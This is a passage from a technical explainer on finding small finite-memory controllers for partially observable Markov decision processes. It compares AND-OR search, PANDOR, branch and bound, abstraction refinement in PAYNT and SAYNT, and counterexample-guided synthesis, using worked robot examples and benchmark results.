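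- For "never crash", algorithms can approximate the best probability to any precision. They can therefore settle every case except those where the best probability is exactly λ.
- Deciding whether some controller reaches the goal with probability exactly 1 is also possible. It takes exponential time in general and is NP-complete for a fixed amount of memory, according to Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*.
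- Fijalkow and colleagues show how to approximate the best probability of reaching a goal if the current state, the action and the next observation always determine the next state. A robot that once knows its position then never loses it. The small robot does not meet this condition, because action c can take it from s0 to either s1 or s2 and both look narrow.

### What an exhausted search proves

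If every candidate fails, the search has proved only that no controller in that design space reaches λ in the model.

An example from Asadi and colleagues, adapted here to a robot, shows how much the amount of memory can matter. The robot stands in front of a closed door that it can't see. Each time it waits, a closed door opens with probability 1/2, say, and then stays open. If the robot drives, it gets through an open door but crashes into a closed one. After m waits, driving succeeds with probability 1 − (1/2)^m.

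A deterministic controller with k nodes can wait at most k − 1 times before driving, because if it returned to an earlier node while still waiting, it would repeat the same loop forever. With λ = 0.99, the robot has to wait seven times, so it needs eight nodes. A search through all 105 million controllers with seven nodes would correctly find none that works, although one more node is enough. A single node is also enough if the controller is randomized, so that the robot drives with probability 0.005 at each step and otherwise waits. With λ = 1, every controller fails, however much memory it has.

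This also happens in less artificial problems. For a maze with extra constraints, Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that no controller with one or two nodes works, then found a three-node controller that does.

Sometimes a mathematical bound can replace the search. Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, prove a lower bound on how much any controller with a given amount of memory must lose compared with one that remembers everything. Their bound concerns discounted rewards, where later rewards count for less, rather than probabilities. In one example, a controller tracks an object that moves randomly around a ring of K positions and earns a reward of 1 whenever it names the right position. At each step, the sensor shows the position with probability q and otherwise shows only how far the object has just moved. With discount factor γ and M memory nodes,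 where M is a power of two that divides K, the smallest possible loss is

γ(1 − q) / (1 − γ) · (1 − M/K).

For K = 16, q = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, a perfect score is 10. The best controllers score 6.625 with four nodes, 7.75 with eight and 10 with sixteen. An engineer who needs a score of 8 can therefore rule out every eight-node controller without checking any, but can still meet the requirement with sixteen nodes.

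An engineer can rule out controllers of every size by comparing the problem with an easier one, in which the robot sees the full state. Seeing more can only help, so no controller for the small robot can reach the goal with probability above 0.9125, whatever its memory. This rules out λ = 0.95 but not λ = 0.75, which all four memoryless candidates fail to reach. The structure of this model rules out 0.75 too. The robot knows that it is in s0 whenever the view is open, and it has only one decision left in the narrow passage. The only useful thing it can remember there is whether it arrived by c or d. Even a controller that remembers this can do no better than c followed by left, so 0.725 is the best probability that any controller can achieve.

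## Building a controller step by step and rejecting it early

A search can reject a controller before choosing all of its rules (the entries of the controller's table). If the small robot starts with action d, it crashes immediately with probability 0.1, whatever it would have done in the narrow passage. With λ = 0.95, this rules out both candidates that use d. The search can start with an empty controller, simulate its runs, and add a rule only when a run reaches a situation that has no rule yet. If the rules chosen so far cause too many failures, the search discards every controller that contains them.

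### Search without probabilities

Researchers first built such searches for models without probabilities, where an action has several possible outcomes and the controller must succeed whichever one occurs. Hu and De Giacomo (2013), in *A Generic Technique for Synthesizing Bounded Finite-State Controllers*, use an AND-OR search. At an OR node the program chooses a rule, and one good choice is enough. At an AND node it goes through the outcomes of an action, and the controller has to handle all of them. For each pair (s, n) of model state and memory node that a run reaches, there are four cases:

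- If s is a goal state, the run has succeeded, and the program moves on to the next outcome.
- If the run has visited this pair before, or no action is possible, the run has failed. The program returns to its most recent choice and tries another option.
- If the controller already has a rule for this node and observation, the program applies it and examines every possible next state.
- Otherwise, the program chooses an action and a next node, adds them as a new rule, and continues.

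For example, a robot starts at end A of a corridor and has to visit end B and come back. It can move left or right, and it observes A, B or a blank cell. The program first chooses "right, stay in node 1" for A and for blank cells, which takes the robot to B. For B, the program tries "left, stay in node 1". In the next blank cell, the robot follows the earlier rule and moves right again, so it would move between that cell and B forever. The program detects the loop when the robot returns to the same position in the same node, and it rejects the run. It then changes the rule at B to "left, go to node 2" and adds a rule for moving left through blank cells in node 2. The finished controller needs four rules and works for corridors of any length. A full table would have six entries with four options each, so rejecting the three rules that caused the loop eliminated 4³ = 64 tables at once.

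The search is sound and complete for a given number of nodes. On a harder version, with four corridors in a square, Hu and De Giacomo found a four-node controller in 0.21 seconds and proved in 1.86 seconds that no smaller one works. An earlier method took 5,730 seconds, though on a slower computer.

A similar algorithm in *Constraint-Based Controller Synthesis in Non-Deterministic and Partially Observable Domains* (Pralet, Verfaillie and colleagues, 2010) also records which rules each failed run used. It can then return directly to the last rule that contributed to the failure, skipping more recent but unrelated choices.

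The small robot cannot satisfy such a strict requirement, and neither can most real robots. Treszkai and Belle (2020), in *A Correctness Result for Synthesizing Plans With Loops in Stochastic Domains*, point out that Hu and De Giacomo's planner reports failure whenever every controller has at least one run that either cannot reach the goal or repeats a pair. Every candidate for the small robot can crash, so the planner would reject all four. It would also reject a controller for a robot that sometimes fails to grip an object and tries again, even if the robot always succeeds eventually. However, Hu and De Giacomo count a repeated pair as success when they use their solver to combine software services that must keep answering requests, because the system can continue in the same way forever.

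### Bounds from the runs seen so far

Treszkai and Belle's algorithm, PANDOR, is a probabilistic AND-OR search. A run terminates when the controller chooses a special action, stop, and succeeds if it stops in a goal state. The total likelihood of termination (LTER) is the sum of the probabilities of all terminating runs, and the total likelihood of goal termination (LGT) is the sum for the successful runs only. PANDOR looks for a controller with at most a given number of nodes and an LGT of at least λ. For the small robot, where reaching the goal or crashing ends the run, LGT is the probability of reaching the goal.

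While simulating, PANDOR maintains two bounds on LGT. The lower bound is the total likelihood of the successful runs found so far. The upper bound is 1 minus the total likelihood of the runs that have failed or can never terminate. PANDOR accepts the controller once the lower bound reaches λ, and rejects it once the upper bound falls below λ.

Rejecting a controller also rules out every extension of it. The failed runs used only rules the controller already had, so they stay just as likely whatever rules the program adds.

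For "c with left", the bounds develop as follows if the program examines the outcomes in this order:

| Run | Likelihood | Lower bound | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s0, s1, goal | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1 |
| s0, s1, crash | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| s0, s2, goal | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| s0, s2, crash | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| s0, back to s0 | 0.2 | 0.725 | 0.725 |

With λ = 0.5, PANDOR accepts the controller after the first run, without simulating s2. With λ = 0.95, it rejects the controller after the second run. With λ = 0.7, it has to examine everything.

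The order in which PANDOR examines outcomes affects how much work a rejection saves. With λ = 0.95, if PANDOR examines the crash first after choosing d, the upper bound drops to 0.9 and PANDOR rejects both candidates with d at once. If it examines s1 first, it chooses a rule for the narrow passage before it finds that crash, and it rejects "d with left" and "d with right" separately. PANDOR always returns to its most recent choice, without the jumps that Pralet and colleagues use.

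### Loops

The last row of the table requires a separate calculation, because the robot can stay in s0 any number of times. Whenever it returns to the same pair, the controller and the model behave as before. The run through s1 to the goal has likelihood 0.54 with no extra stay in s0, 0.2 × 0.54 with one, 0.2² × 0.54 with two, and so on. This geometric series sums to 0.54 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.675. Including the successful runs through s2, the total is 0.58 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.725, the same value that the model checker's equation gave. The likelihood of failure also grows, from 0.22 to 0.22 / 0.8 = 0.275.

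A simpler version of PANDOR, which counts every repeated pair as a failure, is sound but not complete. For this controller, it would end with both bounds at 0.58 and wrongly reject the controller at λ = 0.7.

Loops can also lie inside other loops. PANDOR numbers the pairs on the current run 0, 1, 2 and so on, and works backwards from the end. Let g(k) be the probability of reaching the goal from pair k − 1 without returning to that pair or an earlier one. Then

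g(k) = a(k) + p(k) · g(k + 1) / (1 − ℓ(k)).

Here p(k) is the probability of stepping from pair k − 1 to pair k, and a(k) is the contribution of successful runs that begin with a different step. The loop probability ℓ(k) is the probability of leaving pair k and returning to it before visiting any earlier pair. At the start of the run, LGT = g(1) / (1 − ℓ(0)).

Suppose a robot always drives from room A to room B. From B, it stays put with probability 0.5, slides back to A with probability 0.2, reaches the goal with probability 0.2 and crashes with probability 0.1. Dividing the last three probabilities by 1 − 0.5 removes the inner loop at B, so when the robot leaves B, it returns to A with probability 0.4, reaches the goal with probability 0.4 and crashes with probability 0.2. The outer loop from A to B and back then has probability 0.4, so the robot eventually reaches the goal with probability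 0.4 / (1 − 0.4) = 2/3.

This amounts to solving the chain's equations by eliminating one state at a time. With exact arithmetic, the two bounds therefore meet after finitely many runs, whereas the bounds of interval iteration may get closer without ever meeting.

Several loops together can trap a robot even if it could leave each one on its own. Treszkai and Belle give an example with three states. The system moves from s2 to s1 or s0 with probability 0.5 each. It always moves from s0 to s1, and from s1 back to s2. Each of the two loops has likelihood 0.5, so the system could leave either one if it were the only loop, just as the robot can leave its loop in s0. But together the loops have probability 1, so no run terminates. The formula would divide by zero here. PANDOR therefore checks whether the loops and any runs already known to be endless have a total probability of 1. If so, it counts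 them all as non-terminating and lowers the upper bound.

The published pseudocode only tests whether this total is approximately 1. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of leaving for the goal on each pass would eventually reach it with probability 1, but a program with too loose a tolerance would treat the system as trapped and could reject a perfect controller. A model checker avoids this problem because it finds traps from the graph alone.

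### Why the search is sound and complete

Soundness follows from the lower bound, which never exceeds the true LGT because it counts only the controller's actual successful runs, each at most once. So if the lower bound reaches λ, the true LGT is at least λ.

To show completeness, suppose that some controller G within the node limit meets the threshold. PANDOR rejects a partial controller only when its failed and endless runs have a total likelihood above 1 − λ. If all the partial controller's rules belong to G, those runs are also runs of G, so G could not meet the threshold either. PANDOR therefore never rejects a part of G. Whenever a rule is missing, G's rule is among the options, so the search eventually reaches G or accepts another controller first.

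The search also has to finish. There are finitely many pairs, so only finitely many runs end at their first repeated pair. Once PANDOR has examined all of these runs for a controller, the lower and upper bounds are equal and it can decide.

The same argument works if the engineer also sets a minimum for LTER, for example by requiring that at least 80% of runs terminate and at least 60% reach the goal. PANDOR then also rejects a controller if more than 20% of its runs are endless.

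### Cost and tests

In the worst case, PANDOR examines every controller. With |A| actions and |Z| observations, there are (|A|·k)^(k·|Z|) controllers with k nodes. Treszkai and Belle swap the actions and observations, giving the number as less than (k·|Z|)^(k·|A|). For four actions, six observations and two nodes, their formula gives 430 million instead of 69 billion.

Checking each controller can also take exponential time. If an action has up to b outcomes and the longest run without a repeated pair of node and state has h steps, PANDOR may examine about b^h runs, and updating the bounds adds a factor of h². The paper says that h is at most the number of states |S|, but a run can visit each state once in each of the controller's k nodes, so the limit is k·|S|.

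A model checker can check one candidate in polynomial time, so in bad cases PANDOR can be slower than plain enumeration. Suppose a robot passes 30 obstacles in a row, going left or right at random around each one before the two routes meet again. The chain has about 90 states, and a model checker solves it in a single pass. But it has 2³⁰, or about a billion, runs, and PANDOR simulates the states after a meeting point again for every run that gets there. Treszkai and Belle expect such cases to be rare, because most bad controllers fail long before PANDOR has explored the whole model.

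They describe their contribution as purely theoretical and report only preliminary tests. In one, an agent stands on the handrail of a bridge, four steps from the goal, and each step along the handrail has a 0.1 probability of sending it into the river. It observes only whether it is level with the goal. With one node and λ = 0.6, PANDOR found the controller that walks straight along the handrail, which succeeds with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. With two nodes and λ = 0.999, it found one that climbs down, uses the pavement and climbs back up at the end, which always succeeds. This second search took 0.04 seconds, or 7.7 seconds for a handrail of 100 steps.

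Another test used the square of corridors, with five cells on each side and moves that fail half the time. PANDOR found a four-node controller in 11.9 seconds, after 12,784 simulated steps. With five actions, including stop, and five observations, there are about 10²⁶ tables of this size, so the search skipped almost all of them. But a satisfactory controller existed in every reported test, so the results don't show how long PANDOR takes to prove that none exists.

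### Branch and bound

*Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (Meuleau, Kim and colleagues, 1999) also rejects partial controllers, but calculates the upper bound differently. It uses branch and bound to find the controller with the highest expected discounted reward. For each partial controller, the method keeps the fixed rules and lets the remaining choices depend on the true state, which the real controller can't see. This gives an MDP that standard algorithms solve efficiently. The MDP's best value is an upper bound for every completion, and this bound never rises as the method fixes more rules. If the bound is below the value of the best complete controller found so far, the method discards the partial controller. For a threshold problem, it can compare the bound with λ instead.

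*Isomorph-free Branch and Bound Search for Finite State Controllers* (Grześ, Poupart and Hoey, 2013) uses a tighter bound, in which the controller is given the previous state but not the current one. Both papers deal with rewards, but their bounds also apply to the probability of reaching a goal. For the small robot, both bounds are much lower than PANDOR's, which in effect counts every run not yet examined as a success.

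| Rules fixed so far | PANDOR, after any immediate crash | Current state known | Previous state known | Best candidate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1 | 0.9125 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| c | 1 | 0.9125 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| d | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

When λ = 0.95, both branch-and-bound methods reject the whole design space before choosing any rule, but when λ = 0.75, only the one using the bound of Grześ and colleagues does. Their bound is exact here because the robot enters the narrow passage only from s0, which it recognises by the open view, so learning its previous state gives it no new information. In general, both methods' bounds can be well above what any real controller achieves. They also require a calculation over the whole model, while PANDOR simulates only the states that its runs reach.

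Meuleau and colleagues tested their method on slippery mazes with nine observations and four actions. It found the best four-node controller for a maze of almost 1,000 states in under six hours, on the computers of the time. The running time grew almost linearly with the number of states, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the controller. Each node in their controllers has a single action. The program has to fix these actions before the moves between nodes, because otherwise the bound stays at the value for full observation and the program rejects nothing.

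Renumbering a controller's nodes does not change its behaviour, so a search can waste time on copies. Meuleau and colleagues avoid some of these copies by requiring the actions of successive nodes to appear in a fixed order. Grześ and colleagues eliminate all of them. They allow each new transition to lead only to a node already in use or to the one with the next unused number, and reject a partial controller once two of its nodes are certain to behave identically.

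*Computing Policies That Account For The Effects Of Human Agent Uncertainty* (2021) applies the full-observation bound to instructions for people, who may misjudge which state they are in. Treszkai and Belle suggest guiding PANDOR's search with admissible heuristics, which are estimates that are never too pessimistic. Both bounds meet that condition, so they could also speed up PANDOR.

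## Checking whole sets of candidates at once, and adding memory

Meuleau and colleagues bound a partial controller by letting its missing choices depend on the true state. The same bound works for any set of candidates, and abstraction refinement uses it to search from the top down. The program starts with the whole design space, computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability that hold for every candidate in it, and splits the set only if the bounds are inconclusive. *Shepherding Hordes of Markov Chains* (Češka, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method for large sets of Markov chains. Andriushchenko and colleagues later built it into PAYNT, a synthesis tool that uses the model checker Storm.

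### Coloured MDPs

An engineer could put all candidates into one MDP whose first action selects a candidate and whose later states record the choice. For the small robot, this takes 4 × 5 + 1 = 21 states. Model checking this "all-in-one" MDP gives the right answer, but the MDP is as large as all the induced chains together. For the refuelling benchmark, with 877 states and 1.1·10⁴¹ candidates, it would have about 10⁴⁴ states.

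Češka and colleagues make the model small again by no longer tracking which candidate the first action selected. For the small robot, this leaves the five original states, with a free choice of action in each. A coloured MDP adds to such an MDP a record of which choices belong together. In the simplest definition, which Češka and colleagues use in their 2026 work on conditional probabilities, every state has a colour, and a controller is consistent if it takes the same action in all states of the same colour. Here s1 and s2 have the colour "narrow" and s0 has the colour "open", so the consistent controllers are exactly the four candidates. A controller that goes left in s1 and right in s2 is inconsistent.

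For controllers with memory, the states of the MDP are pairs (s, n), an action consists of a robot action and a next node, and the colour of (s, n) is the pair (n, O(s)). The MDP has |S|·k states, however many candidates there are. In a program sketch, a single step can depend on several holes, so Andriushchenko and colleagues colour the actions instead of the states. They label each action in each state with the parameter values it requires, and a controller is consistent if it never uses two different values of the same parameter.

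A consistent controller may leave some parameters unused, for example if it never moves to its second node. One check then covers all the controllers that differ only in those parameters, which plain enumeration would check separately.

### Bounds for a whole set

The program now ignores the colours and treats the model as an ordinary MDP, whose controller sees the full state. The model checker computes the lowest and highest probability of success over all controllers of this MDP, and every candidate lies between them:

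lowest in the MDP ≤ probability of any candidate ≤ highest in the MDP.

This holds because each candidate corresponds to a consistent controller of the MDP that induces the same chain. The candidates are therefore a subset of the controllers that the model checker considers, and adding controllers to a set cannot raise its minimum or lower its maximum.

For a threshold λ, there are four possible outcomes:

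- If the minimum is at least λ, every candidate passes.
- If the maximum is below λ, every candidate fails, and the program discards the set.
- If neither holds but the controller that achieves the maximum is consistent, that controller is a candidate that passes, and the program can return it.
- Otherwise, the program splits the set and checks each part.

For the small robot, the worst controller takes d, then goes right in s1 and left in s2, which succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.33. The best one takes c, then goes left in s1 and right in s2, which succeeds with probability 0.9125. The four real candidates have success probabilities between 0.53 and 0.725, so these bounds are loose. One check is still enough to show that all candidates pass at λ = 0.3 and that all fail at λ = 0.95.

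At λ = 0.8, the first check is inconclusive. The best controller takes two different actions in "narrow", so the program splits the set on that parameter.

| Set of candidates | Minimum | Maximum | Result for λ = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all four | 0.33 | 0.9125 | split on "narrow" |
| left in "narrow" | 0.53 | 0.725 | all fail |
| right in "narrow" | 0.6125 | 0.63 | all fail |

Three checks therefore prove that no candidate works, and the same three checks also find the best candidate. Once the program has found "c with left" at 0.725, it can discard the other half, where no candidate exceeds 0.63. In general, a search for the best controller raises λ to the value of each improvement it finds, and the sets it has already discarded stay discarded.

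The search always ends, because each split produces smaller sets, and a set with only one candidate has no choices left, so its two bounds are equal. The search is also complete as long as the model checker never underestimates a maximum, because splitting a set removes only inconsistent controllers.

The method saves one check on a set of four, but it can save far more. *Search and Explore* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2023) describes a small POMDP with about 20 billion three-node candidates. PAYNT found the best one after 105 model-checking queries and needed 440 more to prove that no other was better.

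### Choosing where to split

A bad split can make the method slower than enumeration. With λ = 0.8, if the program split the small robot's candidates on "open", the halves would have maxima of 0.9125 and 0.83. Both checks would be inconclusive, and the program would have to check all four candidates separately, making seven checks in total.

PAYNT therefore splits only on parameters for which the best controller is inconsistent. It puts the conflicting values into different parts, so that this controller is no longer available in either. If several parameters are inconsistent, it gives each one a score that estimates how much the conflict matters. For a specification of the form P≥λ, let x(s′) be the highest probability of success from s′. The value of an action in state s is then v(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · x(s′), and the score of a parameter h is

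Σ visits(s) · (largest v(s, a) − smallest v(s, a)), summed over the states s that depend on h.

Here visits(s) is the expected number of visits to s under the best controller, and a ranges over the actions that belong to the conflicting values. For "narrow", the robot makes an average of 0.75 visits to s1 and 0.25 visits to s2. The choice of action changes the probability of success by 0.4 in s1 and by 0.75 in s2, so the score is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.4875.

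On a maze benchmark with 9.4 million candidates, an older version of PAYNT took 50 minutes to find the answer. With this rule and some other optimisations, Andriushchenko and colleagues found it in under a second, after checking 143 sets.

A specification can also contain several requirements. The program discards a set of candidates if they all violate the same requirement, and it stops checking any requirement they all satisfy. For the remaining requirements, it compares the controllers that satisfy each one and splits the set on the parameter where these controllers differ most.

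Small decision trees need a different consistency test, because no simple colouring describes which controllers fit into a tree of a given size. The program by Andriushchenko and colleagues first computes the best controller of the MDP. If this controller is no better than the best tree found so far, the program abandons the set. Otherwise, a constraint solver checks whether a tree of the allowed size can represent the controller. If none can, the program splits the set.

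### Adding memory only where the robot needs it

If every candidate fails, the engineer can allow more memory, but a whole extra node makes the design space vastly larger. In their work on finite-state controllers, Andriushchenko and colleagues instead add memory for one observation at a time. An outer loop starts by running abstraction refinement on memoryless controllers. If no candidate passes, the program returns to the best controller of the MDP, finds the observation whose inconsistencies score highest, and adds one more entry for it to the table.

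If the search finds a candidate but the engineer wants a better one, the program compares that candidate with the best controller for the MDP. It adds memory where the two choose different actions and where a change is expected to bring the largest gain.

The example is a slippery maze with ten cells and a target, in which each move fails with probability 0.1. Two cells look the same, but the robot should go right in one and left in the other. No memoryless controller is certain to reach the target, so the program adds a memory entry for this observation. The second search also fails because of a similar conflict elsewhere, and the program adds an entry there. The third search finds a controller that reaches the target in 7.17 steps on average, and more memory cannot improve on it.

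Adding a memory node also creates duplicate controllers that differ only in how their nodes are numbered. To avoid these duplicates, the program removes a different one of the two conflicting actions from each node. In the maze, when the robot sees the ambiguous view, it can no longer go left in the first node or right in the second.

This restriction can also tighten the bounds. In the small robot example, suppose λ = 0.8 and the program adds an entry for "narrow". Without the restriction, the controller of the MDP can still go left in s1 and right in s2 from either node, so the upper bound stays at 0.9125. With the restriction, one node always goes right and the other always goes left, and the controller has to choose the next node in s0, before the robot arrives in s1 or s2. The upper bound drops to 0.725, which is below λ, so a single check rejects the whole set.

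The first restriction is safe, but several together can exclude the best controller. On a refuelling model, the program added eight entries in 2.6 seconds and reached a probability of 0.63, while a 170-second search of ordinary two-node controllers reached 0.67. Without the restriction, however, the program kept adding memory for the same observation on one maze and never found the best controller.

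Small amounts of memory often help a lot. In a hallway model with 61 states, the best memoryless controller needs 18.5 steps on average. One extra memory entry reduced this to about 16 steps, and the computation took less than a second. In a grid model, four extra entries raised the probability of success to 0.93, which equals the upper bound for a controller that sees the full state. More memory could not improve on this, so the outer loop could stop.

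A complete search becomes too slow for models with hundreds of observations. For a drone model, Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed every choice on which the best controller of the MDP was consistent and searched only the remaining choices. A controller found this way still has a guaranteed probability, but a failed search no longer proves that no suitable controller exists.

### Combining the search with beliefs

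Another family of methods does not limit memory in advance. They track the belief, which is the probability of each possible state given everything the robot has done and observed. If the current belief is b, and the robot takes action a and then observes z′, the new belief in a state s′ that looks like z′ is

b′(s′) = Σ b(s) · p(s′ | s, a) / (probability of observing z′), summed over all s.

If the small robot takes c and then sees "narrow", it is in s1 with probability 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 and in s2 with probability 0.25. Going left then succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725. After d, the probabilities of s1 and s2 are 5/9 and 4/9, and going right succeeds with probability 0.7, or 0.63 once the initial risk of a crash is included. This confirms that no controller can do better than 0.725, however much memory it has.

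The beliefs are the states of a new MDP, which the robot observes fully. This belief MDP is tiny for the small robot but can be infinite for other models. Storm explores only part of it. Wherever it stops, it uses the probability of success of a simple, known controller that takes over from there. The result is a real controller, so its probability of success is a lower bound on the best controller's.

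In *Search and Explore*, Andriushchenko and colleagues combine this method with PAYNT in a tool named SAYNT, which alternates between a minute of search and ten seconds of belief exploration. The search supplies better controllers to take over where the exploration stops, and the exploration supplies a list of useful actions for each observation. The search tries these actions first and gives each observation at least as many memory entries as there are useful actions for it. In the example with 20 billion candidates, this cut the number of queries to about a tenth, and the search found the best controller after 23 queries instead of 105.

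The researchers gave each method 15 minutes per model. The last column below gives the better of the two controllers that SAYNT produces.

| Model | Objective | Belief exploration | PAYNT | SAYNT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lanes+ | fewest steps | 18,870 | 8,223 | 4,805 |
| Refuel-20 | highest probability | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Drone-4-2 | highest probability | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Hallway | fewest steps | 12.55 | 15.54 | 12.55 |

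On Lanes+, which the researchers built to be hard for both methods, the best possible value is 4,805. Across the benchmarks, SAYNT improved on the better single method by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 40%. It also used between a quarter and a third of the computer memory that belief exploration needed alone, which often reached the 64 GB limit. On a model with rocks to collect, SAYNT took 235 seconds to find the same result that belief exploration found in 15.

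Better controllers may exist for the other three models in the table. For Refuel-20, SAYNT reached 0.24, while the best known upper bound is 0.99.

SAYNT outputs two controllers, one based on beliefs and one from the search, and they can differ greatly in size. On the model Query-s3, the belief-based controller earns an expected reward of 511.3 and takes about 7,700 table entries to store. The one from the search earns 509.5 with 26 entries. An engineer who wants to read the controller, or run it on a small chip, would probably accept the slightly lower reward.

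In *Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies*, Bork, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) argue that exhaustive search for small controllers takes an extreme amount of computation and does not scale when the task needs a larger controller. They instead start from a strategy that belief exploration has already produced, stored as a table that maps observation sequences to actions. An automaton-learning algorithm turns this table into a compact finite-state controller. Where the table has gaps, the algorithm uses heuristics to choose actions, which sometimes improves the result. This method handles models that PAYNT cannot, but it cannot prove that no controller of a given size reaches λ.

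### A maze and a meeting

Two case studies by Andriushchenko and colleagues show what a complete search can prove. In the first, a robot starts in a random cell of a slippery maze and sees only the walls next to it. It has to reach the goal with the highest possible probability while avoiding two traps. On average, it must also visit cells with coins at least 10 times and dangerous cells fewer than 7 times. These requirements conflict because collecting coins keeps the robot away from the goal.

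| Memory nodes | Candidates | Result | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or 2 | not given | no controller meets both constraints | 1 second |
| 3 | 4.1·10¹¹ | best controller reaches the goal with probability 0.943 | found in 42 seconds, proved best after 2.5 minutes |
| 4 | 1.8·10¹⁶ | a controller reaches 0.946 | found in about 9 minutes |

PAYNT had covered only 8% of the four-node controllers when it reached the 30-minute limit, so 0.946 is a lower bound on the four-node optimum. The three-node optimum is exactly 0.943. With λ = 0.945, the search would prove that three nodes are too few and find a four-node controller that works.

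The four-node controller heads for a top corner, which it can recognise, and then moves back and forth among the coins. Because the floor is slippery, its moves sometimes fail, and it has only about a 20% chance of reaching the middle cell, from where it goes on to the goal. The slips delay it long enough to make the required visits, so it needs no memory nodes to count them.

In the second study, two agents have to meet anywhere on an 8-by-8 grid with obstacles, in as few steps as possible on average. They can't communicate, and each sees only the obstacles next to it. Each agent can be in 48 positions, so the model has 48² = 2,304 states. If the program ignores the colours, it in effect assumes that both agents always know both positions. This makes the resulting bounds optimistic, but they were good enough.

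PAYNT proved within a second that no pair of memoryless controllers is certain to meet. With two nodes per agent there are about 10¹⁸ pairs, and PAYNT found the best one in 15 seconds. When each move failed with probability 0.1, the search took 10 minutes, and the best pair met after 6.76 steps on average.

The researchers then weakened the sensors, so that one agent could detect obstacles only to its east and the other only to its west. After 17 minutes, PAYNT found the best pair, which needs 9.77 steps. The agents head for a fixed meeting place, and the one that would arrive first pauses on every other step, which makes a meeting along the way more likely.

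### When the abstraction is too coarse or too large

The number of candidates is a poor guide to how long the search will take. In a benchmark where a controller balances a pole, PAYNT covered 1.1·10¹⁵ candidates by checking 146 sets. For the power manager, with 16,200 candidates, it checked about 3,700 sets. In their work on conditional probabilities, Češka and colleagues solved a model with 1.8·10¹⁴ candidates in 21 seconds. Another model, with 8.6·10¹¹ candidates and only 251 states, was still unsolved after 15 minutes and about a million checks.

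The bounds are coarse when knowing the true state would help the controller a lot. The program then has to split the design space into very small sets before any maximum falls below λ. Češka and colleagues found in their 2019 experiments that the threshold λ also strongly affects the running time.

Colours can only require that two choices be the same. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* gives an example they cannot express, in which an agent must move in different directions on blue and yellow tiles. PAYNT's abstraction refinement does not support such constraints, or a limit on the cost of a design. Of 106 problems without them, it solved 86 within 30 minutes each.

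The MDP can also be too large to check quickly, since it contains every state that any candidate might reach. In the meeting grid with two nodes per agent, the MDP has 9,216 states, while some of the candidates' chains have only four. The problem is worse in DecTiger, a standard test in which two agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors. Almost every action can lead to almost every state, and good controllers need a lot of memory. After 1,900 seconds, PAYNT's best pair had three nodes per agent and a value of −2.28. A specialised method reached 8.22 with more than 40 nodes per agent, though it took 4,160 seconds.

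On a slippery grid with 900 states, the MDP was 15 times larger than the chains of individual candidates. With its standard settings, PAYNT found no acceptable controller in 30 minutes. It found one in three seconds when Andriushchenko and colleagues also had it test single candidates and use the bounds to generalise from the candidates that failed.

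## Learning from failed candidates, and how the search methods compare

Abstraction refinement starts with all candidates and works down to smaller sets. Counterexample-guided search works in the opposite direction. It tests a single candidate, finds the part of the controller that caused the failure, and removes every other candidate that shares this part. *Counterexample-Driven Synthesis for Probabilistic Program Sketches* brought the idea to probabilistic programs in 2019. The search repeats four steps:

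1. A constraint solver, such as Z3, proposes a candidate that the search has not yet ruled out.
2. The model checker computes the candidate's probability of success. If it reaches λ, the search returns the candidate.
3. Otherwise, the program looks for a counterexample, a part of the induced chain that is enough by itself to prove the failure. The parameter values that this part depends on form the conflict.
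4. The solver adds a rule that forbids this combination of values.

The solver stores the remaining candidates as a logical formula, so it never has to list them. A conflict removes only candidates that fail, and it always removes at least the one just tested, so the search ends. If the solver runs out of candidates, then no candidate reaches λ.

### The critical part of a chain

To test whether a set C of states forms a counterexample, the program keeps only the transitions that leave states in C and assumes the best possible outcome everywhere else. For a specification P≥λ(F goal), it treats every state outside C as the goal. If the probability of success is still below λ, then C is critical, because the candidate fails however the states outside C behave. For an upper limit on the probability of a crash, the program assumes that states outside C never lead to a crash.

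Suppose λ = 0.95 and the solver proposes "d with left" for the small robot. Let C contain s0 and the crash state. From s0, the robot moves to s1 or s2 with total probability 0.9, and both count as successes. It crashes with probability 0.1, so it succeeds with probability at most 0.9. Only the parameter "open" matters in C, so the conflict is "open = d". This conflict also rules out "d with right", so the model checker never has to examine that candidate. PANDOR rejected both candidates at once only if it happened to examine the crash first, but here the order doesn't matter.

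The candidate "c with left" also fails, but its conflict is larger. After c, the robot eventually reaches s1 or s2 with probability 1, so counting both as successes gives a bound of 1. The program has to include the narrow passage to prove the failure, so the conflict contains both parameters and removes only this candidate.

A candidate may fail to meet a lower bound on success because one of its own rules traps the robot. For example, a robot that enters a parking bay with probability 0.5 and then follows the rule "stay" succeeds with probability at most 0.5. If the conflict contained only the rule that sent the robot into the bay, it would also remove candidates that make the robot leave the bay and reach the goal. The 2019 method avoids this by adding the states from which the robot cannot reach the goal to the critical set, so the conflict also includes the rule "stay".

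### Why small conflicts matter

A conflict fixes the values of some parameters and rules out every candidate with those values, regardless of its other parameters. In a table with 12 entries and eight options per entry, a conflict over three entries removes 8⁹, or about 134 million, candidates, while a conflict over four entries removes only about 17 million. In the power-manager sketch with 16,200 candidates, a queue with room for one request loses too many requests whatever the power modes are, so the search can discard all 1,620 candidates with that queue size.

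A counterexample with fewer states does not always give a smaller conflict. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe a chain whose failure can be proved with either three or four states. The three states depend on two parameters and the four states on only one, so the larger counterexample gives the smaller conflict and is more useful.

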